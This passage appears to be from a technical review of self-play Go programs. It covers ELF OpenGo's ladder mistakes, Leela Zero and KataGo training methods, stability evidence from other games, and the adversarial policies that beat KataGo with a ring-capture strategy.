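Minigo's developers independently described the same self-perpetuating loop. When one of them reversed the results of randomly chosen training examples, reversing 5% was enough to raise the value error dramatically. ELF OpenGo allows a 5% rate of wrongful resignations, although only games that end in resignation can be affected.

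*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* describes a similar loop in the endgame. An early design left late endgame positions out of training to stop noisy positions from very long endgames dominating the buffer. It also searched those positions less. The network became bad at finishing won games, so 27–32% of games reached the maximum length without a result. The program labelled those games with its own estimates, which were unreliable for the same reason, and eventually over a third of new training positions had such labels. Deleting the old games would not have been enough, because the network trained on them was still producing more like them.

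### Robust up to amateur level

The paper says that the method may require a lot of tuning. This seems to conflict with the slides, which describe training as "quite stable" and list faults that did not stop it from working, including the missing policy signal and wrong batch-normalisation figures. Minigo's first program also learned with much of its code wrong, so well that its developers were shocked.

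Both descriptions can be right, because they refer to different levels of play. Self-play with search corrects so many mistakes that even a faulty system reaches amateur strength. Near top strength, the same faults can stop progress. The early progress also makes bugs hard to find, since developers have little reason to suspect one in a program that has been improving for weeks.

According to the slides, the system still trained "1/3 of the time" when the positions within each minibatch were strongly correlated. If this means that one attempt in three succeeded, runs with identical settings succeeded or failed by chance. A single run per setting would then be a poor basis for comparison, and Facebook reports only one for each value of c_puct and each training mode. Plaat adds that settings can interfere with each other, so the best c_puct at 1,600 rollouts may not be the best at 800.

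The experiments help little with the central puzzles of the training run. All four controlled comparisons measure overall strength. Facebook tried a larger search on the ladder positions, but it did not test whether any of the other choices affects ladders, or whether any of the choices reduces the swings in strength.

Lees and Matiisen tested the stability of training with runs that each needed only two GPUs. Their checkpoints were getting worse against earlier ones, so they trained again with a buffer twice as large and randomly rotated boards, and then a third time with a quarter of the games against past checkpoints. The final rating rose each time. They introduced the larger buffer and the rotations together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

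Facebook could have tested whether wider exploration in training helps a program discover ladders by running the three networks from the c_puct experiment on the 800 ladder positions. This would have taken a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the networks.

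## What later Go programs showed about ladders, 2019 to 2026

ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders could come from AlphaZero's training method, the size of the network, or the lack of ladder information in the input. Facebook's run used only one method, network size and kind of input, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. Later Go programs varied all three, though rarely one at a time.

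### Seven Leela Zero networks and one ladder

Leela Zero kept AlphaGo Zero's method and its plain input while its networks grew from 5 blocks to 40. A 3-dan player who posts as xela compared seven of these networks in *How LZ reads out ladders*, giving each 2,000 rollouts on four questions.

All four concern the same ladder, in which White chases a black stone from the lower left towards the upper right. On one board the ladder works, so White should start it and Black should not run. On the other, black stones in the upper right break the ladder, so White should not start it, and if White does start it, Black should run.

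The table shows the probability each network's policy gave to starting the ladder, before any search. The last column shows how many of the 2,000 search rollouts went to that move in the case where the ladder fails.

| Network | Blocks | Policy, ladder works | Policy, ladder fails | Rollouts on the failing ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 |
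| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 |

The first six networks rated the move almost the same whether or not the ladder worked, so on these boards, at least, their policies did not account for the stones in the far corner. The 40-block network's policy accounted for them without reading out the ladder. When the ladder worked, its search never tried running with the black stone.

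The other networks depended on the search. Networks 57 and 91 read out the ladder and rejected the losing move. Network 57 needed a little over 500 rollouts to do this. Networks 116, 157 and 173 were much stronger players but chose the losing move.

Network 116 shows how this happened. It predicted that Black would answer the atari by playing elsewhere and gave running a probability of only 6%, so the search spent just 34 rollouts on it. Those rollouts followed the chase but stopped several lines short of the ladder breaker, at a position where the network gave White a 79% chance of winning. In xela's interpretation, the network had become confident enough to stop reading early but was not yet good enough to judge the position correctly.

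A network can therefore start getting a ladder wrong as it improves, without losing anything it had learned. The weaker network gets the ladder right because it makes no confident prediction about it, so the search follows the ladder to the end. This may also be why ELF OpenGo's ladder mistakes rose at times while its overall strength was still increasing.

Network 45 failed in the opposite way. It had trained on about 1.5 million self-play games and could challenge dan-level amateurs, but it had not learned how a ladder works, and in many of its variations White gave atari from the wrong side. When the ladder worked, it chose a different move. Even when xela ran a search of a million rollouts, 967,909 went to the wrong move and 13,831 to the ladder. The slightly larger network 91 got that question right, but its value estimate did not help during the chase. One move before the end, it gave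 Black a 69% chance of winning, and after White's next move it gave White 100%.

### What one board can show

Uberdude raised the main objection in the same thread. Instead of reading the board, the largest network might be relying on a fixed association in its policy, such as "a ladder towards the upper right is good for Black if there are black stones up there". The original four questions cannot distinguish between these two explanations. Uberdude suggested moving the stones to the left one point at a time, until they no longer break the ladder, and checking whether and how sharply the network's answer changes.

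Uberdude also remembered that Leela Zero networks from around number 157 tended to play as if ladders work, while ELF OpenGo tended to play as if they don't. The table supports the claim about Leela Zero, and the retrained prototype that favored running out a working ladder fits the claim about ELF OpenGo. If two programs with the same method and input learned opposite tendencies, the cause was probably chance differences in their training games.

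Dave Sigaty, a 6-dan player, found a blind spot in a later network, number 266. He started the working ladder and then placed a black stone in the upper right that broke it. The network favored a White reply near the new stone that did not repair the ladder. Black could then run, but the search tried running only three times in 1.3 million rollouts. When Sigaty played the running move himself, the search found the problem within 2,000 rollouts. A 15-block KataGo network, which receives ladder information as input, handled the same position in 252 rollouts.

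A large network's certainty thus helps it skip a hopeless ladder but becomes a weakness when a later move changes the outcome. xela similarly concluded that the smaller networks' policy overrides nearly everything else and that only a huge search can correct it.

The test also does not isolate the effect of size. Leela Zero's larger networks came later, so network 258 had more training than network 173 as well as twice as many blocks. Wu also notes that Leela Zero sometimes trained on games from ELF OpenGo's networks, so the two projects are not fully independent. Still, network 173, which has 20 blocks like ELF OpenGo, made the kind of mistake that Facebook reported.

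### Inside the 40-block network

In 2023, researchers looked inside Leela Zero's 40-block network to see how it detects ladder breakers. They made 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair had the same ladder, but only one had a ladder breaker. The ladder's starting point and the breaker's position varied between pairs. Without search, the policy gave the move that continues the chase an average probability of about 40% when there was no breaker and 3.4% when there was one.

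To find the part of the network responsible, they ran it on the board without a breaker and overwrote some of its intermediate numbers with those it had computed for the board with one. If the output then changes as though the breaker were there, those numbers carry the information. The researchers measured the effect in log-probabilities of the ladder move:

```
effect = (after overwriting − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)
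```

An effect of 0% means that the overwritten numbers don't matter, and 100% means that they account for the whole difference.

Each block of this network outputs 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. The researchers overwrote the same channel in each of the first five blocks, replacing 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers that the 40 blocks output. This had an effect of 79.9%, enough to lower the probability of the ladder move from about 40% to about 6%. The next most influential channel had an effect of 15.7%.

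The judgement also forms early. Information travels two points per block, so the breaker in the researchers' example needs about four blocks to affect the ladder move at all, and the channel reacts almost as soon as the information can arrive. This counts against xela's guess that the first five or ten blocks deal with basic shapes and only the later ones take in more of the board.

One channel responds to breakers in many different places, so this network does more than memorise specific ladders. But it generalises less than a beginner does. It has a separate channel for each of the four directions in which a ladder can run, although direction makes no difference under the rules of Go. It was also much less accurate on ladders when the chase had already lasted fewer or more moves than in the chosen examples. The researchers suspected that long ladders were too rare in the training games.

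The channel seems to signal that a certain diagonal contains a stone, and other parts of the network determine whether that matters. It does not recognise ladders. When the researchers moved a stone so that the board no longer had a ladder, the channel's values hardly changed, while the policy changed completely. The researchers could explain only part of how the channel arises. The 154 earlier features they identified as important reproduce about 40% of its effect.

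A weaker form of Uberdude's objection still holds. Each pair compares a breaker with no breaker, rather than with a harmless stone just outside the ladder's path, so the experiment does not show how precisely the network locates the edge of that path. It also does not show how the network uses this knowledge in a search. Network 266, from the same series, overlooked a ladder breaker for more than a million rollouts. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a comparable gap between knowledge and play in a chess network, where learned preferences override the network's own look-ahead.

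### Why a network may have no reason to learn ladders

The early position of this channel confirms that a 20-block network is deep enough to read ladders. David Wu had studied how networks learn ladders before he built KataGo. Around the start of 2018, he trained small networks only to mark the stones that a ladder could capture, and they learned this easily. Networks of three or four blocks could judge ladders up to about ten points long, close to the furthest that information could travel through so few layers. Near that limit they were less certain, giving a working ladder a probability of about 70% instead of more than 95%.

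Wu then designed a network block for longer ladders. It shifts each row of the board sideways so that the diagonals become columns, passes information along each whole column, and shifts the rows back. A network with this block could evaluate ladders that extended far beyond the reach of its ordinary layers.

When Wu put the block into a network that learned to predict human moves, the network still did not learn ladders, although the block gave it a convenient way to do so. Wu suspected that the training games were the cause. Strong players avoid ladders that go against them, so a ladder's presence on the board is strong evidence of how it will turn out, and a network can predict moves well without checking the far corner.

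Self-play has a similar problem. xela noticed that networks that assigned a low probability to running from a ladder often assigned a high probability to continuing once the first step had been played. When a program no longer starts bad ladders, a player in its self-play games who has begun to run is usually right to continue.

Wu also tried training one network to both predict moves and mark ladders. It learned short captures, but it learned long ladders well only when he weighted that task so heavily that its move predictions got worse. Computing the ladders separately and adding the result to the network's input finally worked. Even then, the network sometimes tried to escape a ladder that its input marked as working, presumably because human games contain so few examples of that mistake. Wu expected self-play to fix this, since a program that makes the mistake loses the stones.

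These experiments suggest that convolution makes long ladders harder to learn but is not the main obstacle. Even a small convolutional network learns ladders within its reach when it gets a direct training signal about them. Training a network to predict moves and winners gives it only a weak signal about ladders.

### Giving KataGo the answer

KataGo learns from self-play, like ELF OpenGo, but ordinary code works out the ladders before the network evaluates a position. Four of the 18 board-shaped inputs that Wu lists describe ladders. Three mark the stones that a ladder can capture in the current position and in the positions one and two turns earlier. The fourth marks every move that would catch an opposing stone in a ladder. DeepMind had given the first AlphaGo similar help but later dropped it.

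The inputs also make up for a weakness of tree search, which has to solve the same ladder again in each of the hundreds of variations where it appears. A person reads a ladder once and remembers the result until someone plays a stone that could change it. KataGo's code computes the ladders for every position that the network evaluates, so the result is available from the start of each variation.

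According to Wu, a program with these inputs never gets common ladders wrong, as far as he can tell. That is a developer's impression rather than a measured rate. Wu's paper does measure how much Go-specific help contributes to overall strength. He repeated the first two days or so of training with one component missing each time:

| Removed | Elo rating | Loss | Extra training time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
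| nothing | 1329 | – | – |
| Go-specific inputs and rules for passing | 1168 | 161 | 55% |
| global pooling | 1153 | 176 | 60% |

A lead of 161 Elo points corresponds to a win rate of about 72%. The ladder inputs account for an unknown part of that lead, because Wu did not test removing them alone. He removed them together with the inputs for liberties, for stones that no sequence of moves can capture and for the effect of komi, as well as two small rules that speed up the end of the game. KataGo's results therefore show that a program can play at a superhuman level with ladder inputs, but not how badly it would play ladders without them.

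Global pooling is a change to the network's design that computes the average and maximum of some channels over the whole board, at several places in the network, and passes them to every point on the board at once. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that no part of AlphaZero's network could use information from the whole board in a single step. His example is ko, a fight in which the players take turns capturing a stone and need threats elsewhere before they can retake it. Whether to fight a ko depends on whether such threats exist anywhere on the board.

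Pooling helps less with ladders. An average or a maximum can show that there is a white stone somewhere, but not which diagonal it is on, and a ladder depends on the diagonal. Pooling may help a network notice that ladders matter in a position, but it does not replace Wu's diagonal block or the ladder inputs.

Strong players occasionally chase stones along a ladder that fails, because the forcing moves gain something on the other side of the board, as Lee Sedol did in a famous game against Hong Chang-sik. Wu found that ladder inputs make a program worse at finding such plays, because the input marks the ladder as broken and the search explores it less. He accepted this drawback because he estimated that ordinary ladders are at least 100 times as common.

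### A ladder that newer networks misread

Ladder inputs did not remove every mistake. In December 2021, sunshower's *KataGo Ladder Blindness* described a position from a game between KataGo and Leela Zero in which KataGo, as Black, made a losing move that relied on a ladder that did not work. KataGo's highest-rated 40-block network at the time still preferred the move after more than 500,000 rollouts. An older 40-block network, the last from before volunteers took over the training on their own computers, read the same ladder correctly.

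sunshower had first seen the mistake around June and waited to see whether further training would correct it. Half a year later it had not, and the post asks whether continued training can introduce new blind spots.

KataGo's developer replied that the ladder depended on a deep tactic for breaking it, and that this was "not exactly a blind spot, just some misreading". He offered to see whether the position would make a useful training example. A program that misreads explores the right line but evaluates it wrongly, so more search may correct the error, although 500,000 rollouts were not enough here. More search was of little use to network 266 because it hardly explored the critical move.

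The case also shows a limit of the inputs. They cover only ladders on the current board, but this ladder arose several moves later and its outcome depended on another tactic, so the network still had to evaluate that combination itself.

This resembles the loss and relearning in Facebook's run, but one posted position cannot show how many others the newer networks had learned to handle. Finding out would require testing a series of networks on a fixed set of positions, as Facebook did.

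### Proofs and transformers

Recent work takes two approaches to such weaknesses. The first is to prove a local result instead of estimating it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites ELF OpenGo's ladders as one reason for wanting exact answers. Its programs solve problems in which one side must save a group of stones whatever the opponent does.

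The method keeps the search small by identifying which part of the board matters. Suppose White can save a group after a black move. The solver records the points that White's defence depended on, called the relevance zone. If Black's move was outside that zone, the same defence works against every other black move outside it, so the solver can skip those moves. It then searches the moves inside the zone and combines the zones of all the defences into one for the starting position.

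The best version solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book within five minutes each, on a single GPU. It stores the patterns it has proved and reuses them wherever the same stones appear in the same zone, much as a person remembers a ladder. Without the stored patterns, the solver solved 68, and an older method solved 11.

A small neural network guides the search and sometimes misjudges rare patterns completely. In one problem that Black wins, the network gave White a value of 0.99, but the search gradually corrected the estimate and proved the win for Black. In KataGo's terms, this is a misreading that enough search fixes, and the proof establishes that the search is finished.

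Shih and colleagues did not test ladders, which would suit the method less well because its savings depend on a small zone and a long ladder involves points all the way across the board. Even in one of the problems they examined, the solver kept giving atari for longer than necessary, and the zone stretched well beyond the original stones. But exact solvers could provide a precise definition of a mistake, which Facebook's ladder test lacked. Husna and Müller (2025) apply this idea to endgame puzzles, comparing KataGo's moves with perfect play.

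The second approach replaces some of the convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. In a transformer, the design behind large language models, every point on the board can draw information directly from every other point. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one that had transformer blocks in place of three of them. Both networks were trained on a million human games.

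Ju and colleagues tested what the networks had learned about ladders by freezing them and training a small additional output to predict whether the chased stones escape. They collected about 1.65 million ladders, half of which ended in escape, and held out 166,500 for testing. The predictions were 59% accurate with the convolutional network and 80% with the mixed one.

The convolutional network had learned a fair amount about ladders, although its 59% is close to what guessing between equal numbers of escapes and captures would score. The output ranges from −1 for capture to 1 for escape, and anything between −0.5 and 0.5 counted as wrong, so a network that had learned nothing about ladders would probably stay near 0 and get almost none right. Part of the 21-point difference may also reflect confidence rather than what the networks had learned.

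The comparison supports Tian and colleagues' suspicion that convolution is a poor inductive bias for ladders. But both networks were half as deep as ELF OpenGo's, and they learned from human games, which Wu had found to be a poor source of information about ladders. The test also did not involve search or play. Transformers do not fix every weakness that spans the board, either. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a Go program built on a transformer still lost to an attack with circular groups.

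KataGo began to adopt transformers in 2026. Its July release was the first official one to support them, and the project describes the transformer networks as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. The first transformer network joined the main training run on 25 August. No published test seems to have measured how well these networks judge ladders. A useful test would include working and failing versions of the same ladder, as xela's did, and move the ladder breaker one point at a time, as Uberdude suggested. If the new networks still receive the ladder inputs, the test would also have to blank out those inputs, or it would mostly measure the code that computes them.

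## Whether other self-play runs were as unstable, 2019 to 2026

The strength of Facebook's checkpoints swung at every learning rate, and the network lost and relearned some of its skill at ladders. Other self-play runs can help show whether this is normal, but a flat or falling strength curve can have several causes. If a network has forgotten something it could do before, more test games confirm the loss, whereas a dip caused by noise disappears. On a plateau, strength has stopped rising, so small measurement errors can change the order of the checkpoints.

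The runs differ enormously in size:

| Run | Self-play data | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo, 2018–2019 | about 20 million games | 2,008 GPUs, 16 days |
| KataGo, 2019 | 4.2 million games | up to 28 GPUs, 19 days |
| KataGo, 2019–2020 | 1.2 billion positions | about 46 GPUs for most of 157 days |
| Population on 9-by-9 Go, 2020 | 1 million games | – |
| Chess, 2026 | 3.25 million games | 8 GPUs, 2.5 days |
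| Tablut, 2026 | 26 million positions | 2 GPUs |
| Connect Four, 2026 | 14,000 games | – |

### KataGo's cheaper recipe

KataGo's 2019 run became stronger than ELF OpenGo's final model using about 1.4 GPU-years of computing, about a fiftieth of the 74 GPU-years that Wu estimates Facebook used. In three matches of 400 games, one with equal rollouts and two with equal time, KataGo won between 60% and 64% of the games.

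Some of the saving came from starting with a network of 6 blocks and moving up to 10, 15 and finally 20, which made the early games cheap. Wu measured other parts of the recipe by removing them one at a time from two-day runs. Besides global pooling and the Go-specific inputs, he tested four techniques:

| Removed | Elo points lost | Extra training time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the score and who owns each point | 190 | 65% |
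| Mixing short and long searches | 87 | 37% |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 30% |
| Forced rollouts | 53 | 25% |

The ownership predictions help because a game's result is a coarse signal. Training on which points each side held at the end gives the network feedback on which part of the board it misjudged. Mixing long and short searches produces more game results for the same computing. KataGo ran a long search on a quarter of its turns and a much shorter one on the rest, and trained only on the positions with long searches.

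Forced rollouts address the problem of move B, the good move that the search abandons after one bad rating. Once a move at the top of the tree has had a visit, KataGo guarantees it a minimum number:

```
minimum visits = √(2 × P(a) × total rollouts)
```

A move with a probability of 0.05 gets at least 10 visits in a search of 1,000 rollouts. KataGo then subtracts the visits that the ordinary search would not have made, so the policy does not learn to favour bad moves visited only because of the rule.

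The six techniques together account for about a ninefold speed-up. Wu suspects this is an underestimate, because the benefit of some techniques was still growing when the short runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining difference from ELF OpenGo to engineering.

### Averaging, test matches and a growing window

Three other parts of KataGo's training might make its progress steadier. The first is averaging. Each update moves the network's parameters a little, partly in response to whichever positions happened to be in the minibatch. KataGo saves a snapshot after every 250,000 training positions and keeps a running average:

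```
new average = 0.75 × old average + 0.25 × newest snapshot
```

The average becomes a candidate for self-play every fourth snapshot. Averaging partly cancels out random movements in different directions, so it could smooth out jitter from one checkpoint to the next. But four snapshots cover only a million training positions, about half the distance between two of Facebook's checkpoints. Averaging over that distance could hardly prevent a decline like the one in ELF OpenGo's Nash ratings, which lasted for 100,000 minibatches.

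The second part is a test match. A candidate takes over self-play only if it wins at least 100 of 200 games against the current network, a much lower bar than AlphaGo Zero's. The binomial distribution gives the chance of passing each test:

| Candidate's true win rate | Passes KataGo's test | Passes AlphaGo Zero's test |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2% | almost never |
| 45% | 9% | almost never |
| 50% | 53% | 2% |
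| 55% | 93% | 48% |

KataGo's test blocks large drops in strength but lets through many small ones. It also compares each candidate only with the current network, so a series of networks could pass every test even though the last would lose to the first.

The third part is the window of recent data from which training draws its positions. Facebook's buffer held 500,000 games throughout. KataGo's window grows with N, the number of positions recorded so far:

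```
window = 250,000 × (1 + 0.4 × ((N / 250,000)^0.75 − 1) / 0.75)
```

After the first million positions, KataGo's training window covered about half of them, and after 100 million it covered 12%. This discarded the nearly random early games quickly and preserved more variety later. By the end, the window held about 22 million positions, roughly two and a half days of play, while Facebook's buffer turned over in about ten hours. A skill that stopped appearing in self-play games would stay in KataGo's training data longer than in Facebook's.

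There is very little direct evidence that any of this reduces swings. Wu did not remove the averaging or the test match in his experiments. In an informal test, one variant with 600 rollouts on every turn overfitted badly until he doubled the window, but that concerns overfitting rather than swings. KataGo's guide, *Selfplay Training*, describes the test match as useful for catching bugs but optional, since training works fine and runs faster without it.

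The best case for test matches comes from a mistake in another project. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* describes a system that replaced its network with a larger one when the larger network's training loss looked good enough. The new network was about 270 Elo points weaker. The project then began using matches to decide such replacements, but it still published routine updates without them, as Facebook did.

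KataGo also does more than Facebook did to keep unusual positions in its data. It starts 5% of games with highly unusual openings, and in 2.5% of positions it branches off to play an alternative move, which gives it examples of how to punish moves that a full search would not play. If forgetting begins when a kind of position disappears from the buffer, these features should help prevent it. Wu added them mainly to make KataGo better at analysing human games and expects them to have only a limited effect on strength.

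### A curve that rarely fell

KataGo's next major run, from December 2019 to June 2020, is the strongest evidence that a self-play run can improve steadily for months. KataGo's training history rates selected networks from a few tens of thousands of games played among them, with 1,200 rollouts per move. During the first 117 days, the 20-block networks rose from 959 to 1,529 points and the 40-block networks from 1,406 to 1,687. The tables allow 17 comparisons between one network and the next of the same size, including the 30-block networks, and the later network was rated higher each time, by at least 16 points.

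Large swings in strength would probably have turned at least one of those 17 gains into a drop. The earlier illustration of how Facebook might have picked its final model used a standard deviation of 43 points. If each network's strength had varied that much around its trend, and the published gains are the trend, all 17 steps would have gone up only about 3% of the time.

After day 117, when the developers began experimenting with outside data, the ratings of the 20-block networks dipped by 22 points over about two weeks. The developers blame the experiments, some of which did not work. They then cut the learning rate, and the 40-block network gained 229 points in less than two weeks. Facebook also cut its learning rate, to a tenth of the previous value, when it extended its run, but this brought almost no gain and made training unstable.

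The networks in the tables are 3 to 25 days apart. ELF OpenGo's Nash decline lasted about one day, so KataGo could have had many dips of that length that the tables don't show. A decline lasting the same share of KataGo's run, about 7%, would have taken eight days and been more likely to show up.

A run can also lose a particular skill while its rating holds steady. The last 40-block network of this run correctly read the ladder that sunshower posted, but stronger networks trained later misread it. So KataGo's progress is good evidence against large swings in overall strength, but not against small-scale forgetting. The same caution applies to DeepMind's claim, which Plaat repeats, that AlphaGo Zero learned without oscillating or forgetting.

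### A population of programs

Facebook fixed its learning rates in advance and gave the value and policy terms of the loss equal weight throughout. Wu, Wei and Wu (2020), in *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training*, let both settings change as training went on. (Neither Wu is KataGo's author.)

The run trained 16 networks at once. In each round, the networks played self-play games in eight random pairs, and every network trained on all the games. Each network then played six games against every other. Copies of the three strongest replaced the three weakest, with their settings multiplied by 0.8 or 1.2, so good settings could spread while the method kept trying new ones. Training 16 networks instead of one did not increase the number of self-play games, which take most of the computing.

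On a 9-by-9 board, the average learning rate fell from 0.02 to about 0.003 by the halfway point. This is close to the tenfold cut that researchers usually make by hand, so the conventional schedule was about right. But the usual equal weighting was not right for the value term, whose weight rose from 1 to about 7.5, fell to 2 and then stayed between 2 and 4.

The comparison programs in this experiment also seemed to form cycles. Wu and colleagues trained eight ordinary AlphaZero programs with different fixed settings and matched them against each other in sets of 100 games. At one point, every program was losing to at least one of the others. Wu and colleagues interpret this as circular strengths, but noise could also produce it. If a program had a 55% chance of winning each game against each of its seven rivals, with no draws, it would still score below 50% against at least one of them in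 about 63% of such tournaments.

On the full board, the researchers began with a network the same size as ELF OpenGo's. They had trained it until millions of further games brought no improvement, and it won 47% of games against Facebook's final model. They then trained 16 slightly varied copies of it as a population. The win rate rose from 47% to 71% after 30 rounds of 10,000 games and to 74% after 92 rounds, a total gain of about 200 Elo points. Another 100 rounds of ordinary training produced no gain.

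This plateau was clearly not the limit of what a 20-block network could learn, which weakens the suggestion that ELF OpenGo's late plateau came from the network's size. It is less clear that better settings produced the gain. By the end, the average learning rate and value weight had returned to roughly the values at which ordinary training had stalled. Temporary changes in the settings may have helped, but so may the more varied opponents or the repeated replacement of the weakest networks. On the small board, a population with fixed settings did worse than the full method, but this comparison was not run on the large board.

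### Breaking a plateau with old mistakes

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, continued training a strong 9-by-9 Go network for 40 rounds. Ordinary AlphaZero training did not improve the network, but their method, which changes the positions from which games start, raised its win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%, a gain of about 80 Elo points.

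The method looks for positions that the program misjudged, using a quantity called regret. For a position at move t, this is the average squared gap between the search's value V and the final result z over the rest of the game:

```
regret(t) = average of (V − z)² from move t to the end
```

If the program's value stays at 0.8 for the rest of a game it loses, the regret is 3.24. The program stores high-regret positions and starts some of its games from them. It updates the stored regret gradually after each replay, so a position remains a likely starting point until the program has handled it well several times.

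Tsai and colleagues also tried starting games from past positions chosen at random, but this did not help. Ordinary self-play had evidently stopped producing enough of the positions the network still got wrong. Facebook's network may have had the same problem with ladders, though this experiment did not measure whether the method prevents forgetting.

### Late chess checkpoints

The chess run in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* also ended on a plateau. In matches against Stockfish, the newest of three late checkpoints came first with 64 rollouts per move and last with 400.

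At 64 rollouts the scores ranged only from 31.0% to 33.0%, a gap far smaller than its standard error, so they don't rank the networks reliably enough to show that the order reversed. A real reversal is possible in principle, because a network might improve its policy, which matters most in a short search, while its value estimates get worse.

A separate series of 28 ratings, taken over nine hours of further training, is more informative. The first 14 averaged 2,373.7 Elo points and the last 14 averaged 2,376.7. The program had nearly stopped improving, but there is no sign that it was getting weaker.

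### Forgetting on Tablut

Forgetting did occur in Lees and Matiisen's first run on Tablut, where newer checkpoints began to do worse against older ones. The network had separate policy and value outputs for the side attacking the king and the side defending him, because their goals differ, but the outputs for both sides relied on the same blocks. Learning to attack could therefore disturb what the network had learned about defending.

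Their remedies were rotated boards, a larger replay buffer and games against past checkpoints. The buffer grew from eight to 16 rounds of self-play, out of 100. Playing past checkpoints exposes the network again to strategies that its latest opponent no longer uses. With all three remedies, the final network was rated 1,235 points above a random one. This is evidence of stronger play, but the ratings do not measure how much forgetting each change removed.

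In the best run, the network won about 70–80% of its test games against past checkpoints as either side until round 75. Its win rate as defender then fell to 52%, while its win rate as attacker rose to 86%. The network may have been forgetting how to defend, or the rules may favour the attackers, which would matter more as the past checkpoints in the test pool became better at attacking. Lees and Matiisen did not separate these explanations.

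### Checking every move in Connect Four

Most of these measurements depend on an opponent, so a poor result can come from the opponent's strengths as well as the program's weaknesses. Connect Four avoids this problem. Players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows and try to get four in a line. The game is solved, meaning that a computer can work out who wins from any position if both sides play perfectly, so researchers can mark each move as right or wrong without playing a match. Nobody can do this for Go on a full board, but it is partly possible for ladders and other local problems, which is why Facebook's ladder test was useful.

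In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and compared their moves with an exact solver's. Over 60 games, 78.5% of the moves matched. Every game contained at least one mistake, and the first typically came on the first or second move.

The last result is less bad than it sounds. The games averaged 36 moves, and if each move had a 95% chance of being right, only about 16% of games would be perfect. The solver also marks a move as wrong if it wins more slowly or loses sooner than necessary. In one game that Kong and colleagues print in full, the solver marked eight moves as mistakes, but only five of them changed the outcome under perfect play.

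The first of those five mistakes was the opening move. The first player started near the edge, which loses, when starting in the centre would have won. The second player then made a move that allowed a draw, the first player made another losing move, and the second player again allowed a draw. The second player then made a losing move in the drawn position, and the first player won. Because of that result, AlphaZero would train on the position after the bad opening move as a win for the first player. Across all the games, 14% of the positions that were lost for the player to move were labelled as wins for that player.

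The losses also oscillated during training, with sharp spikes in the value loss. This is weak evidence of instability, because the loss depends on games that keep changing. Kong and colleagues tested only the final checkpoints against the solver, so their results do not show whether the programs had once played these positions correctly and then forgotten them. The programs may not have finished learning. When the researchers added the solver's best moves as a training signal, the match rate rose to 84.9%, and the first mistake came about four moves later than before.

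### Comparing small runs with a large one

The Connect Four program played only as many games in its whole training as Facebook's self-play workers finished every 16 minutes, so its mistakes are unsurprising, whereas ELF OpenGo still misplayed ladders after 20 million games. The Tablut run had a small replay buffer and a network that had to learn two different roles, so its forgetting does not show that a large Go run would forget in the same way.

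KataGo is the closest comparison, since it plays the same game at a similar or higher level. Its long run is evidence against the idea that large swings are inevitable in self-play. But KataGo differs from ELF OpenGo in its test match, averaging, data window, openings, search and training targets. It also plays every game to the end, which prevents the loop of early resignations that caused problems in Facebook's run. Nobody has shown which of these differences affect stability.

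Part of the contrast may also come from how the two teams measured strength. A KataGo rating combines games against many other networks, so luck against any one tends to average out. Each point on Facebook's curves is a win rate against a single opponent. If each win rate came from only 100 games, that much noise would have made even KataGo's steady gains of 16 to 60 points look like swings.

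## What attacks on Go programs add, 2022 to 2026

KataGo's steady ratings come from games in which both sides try to play good Go. An opponent could instead look for one kind of mistake and provoke it repeatedly. Facebook's ladder results suggested that even a program that could beat professionals might make such mistakes, but nobody had searched for them systematically in a program of that strength.

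### Training a program to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs, called adversarial policies, solely to beat KataGo. They used AlphaZero's method with two main changes. First, the adversary played its training games against a fixed KataGo network instead of against itself, and learned only from its own moves. Second, its search took the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy.

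The adversary's network has only 6 blocks and starts from random parameters, so it would have lost every early game against KataGo at full strength. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early KataGo checkpoint. As the adversary's win rate rose, they switched to later checkpoints and then gave KataGo more search.

Their first adversary learned to get KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under Tromp-Taylor scoring, then pass too and win. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but it stopped working once KataGo had 32 rollouts per move. When the researchers added a rule against passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

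The researchers repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a few of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In one game they analysed in detail, even someone who had played for a few months might have found a move that saved the ring.

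| KataGo's rollouts per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with a few hundred rollouts. Ten million rollouts is 125 times as many as ELF OpenGo used against the professionals. With only 50 games at that setting, the attacking program's true win rate could be from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% is remarkable for a program that used 600 rollouts per move.

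Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo's network. The adversary is very weak against humans. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. So KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, which makes no sense for a player that loses to novices. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning top narrows towards the tip, so such cycles should become rarer among the strongest players, but this one spans almost the full range of playing strength.

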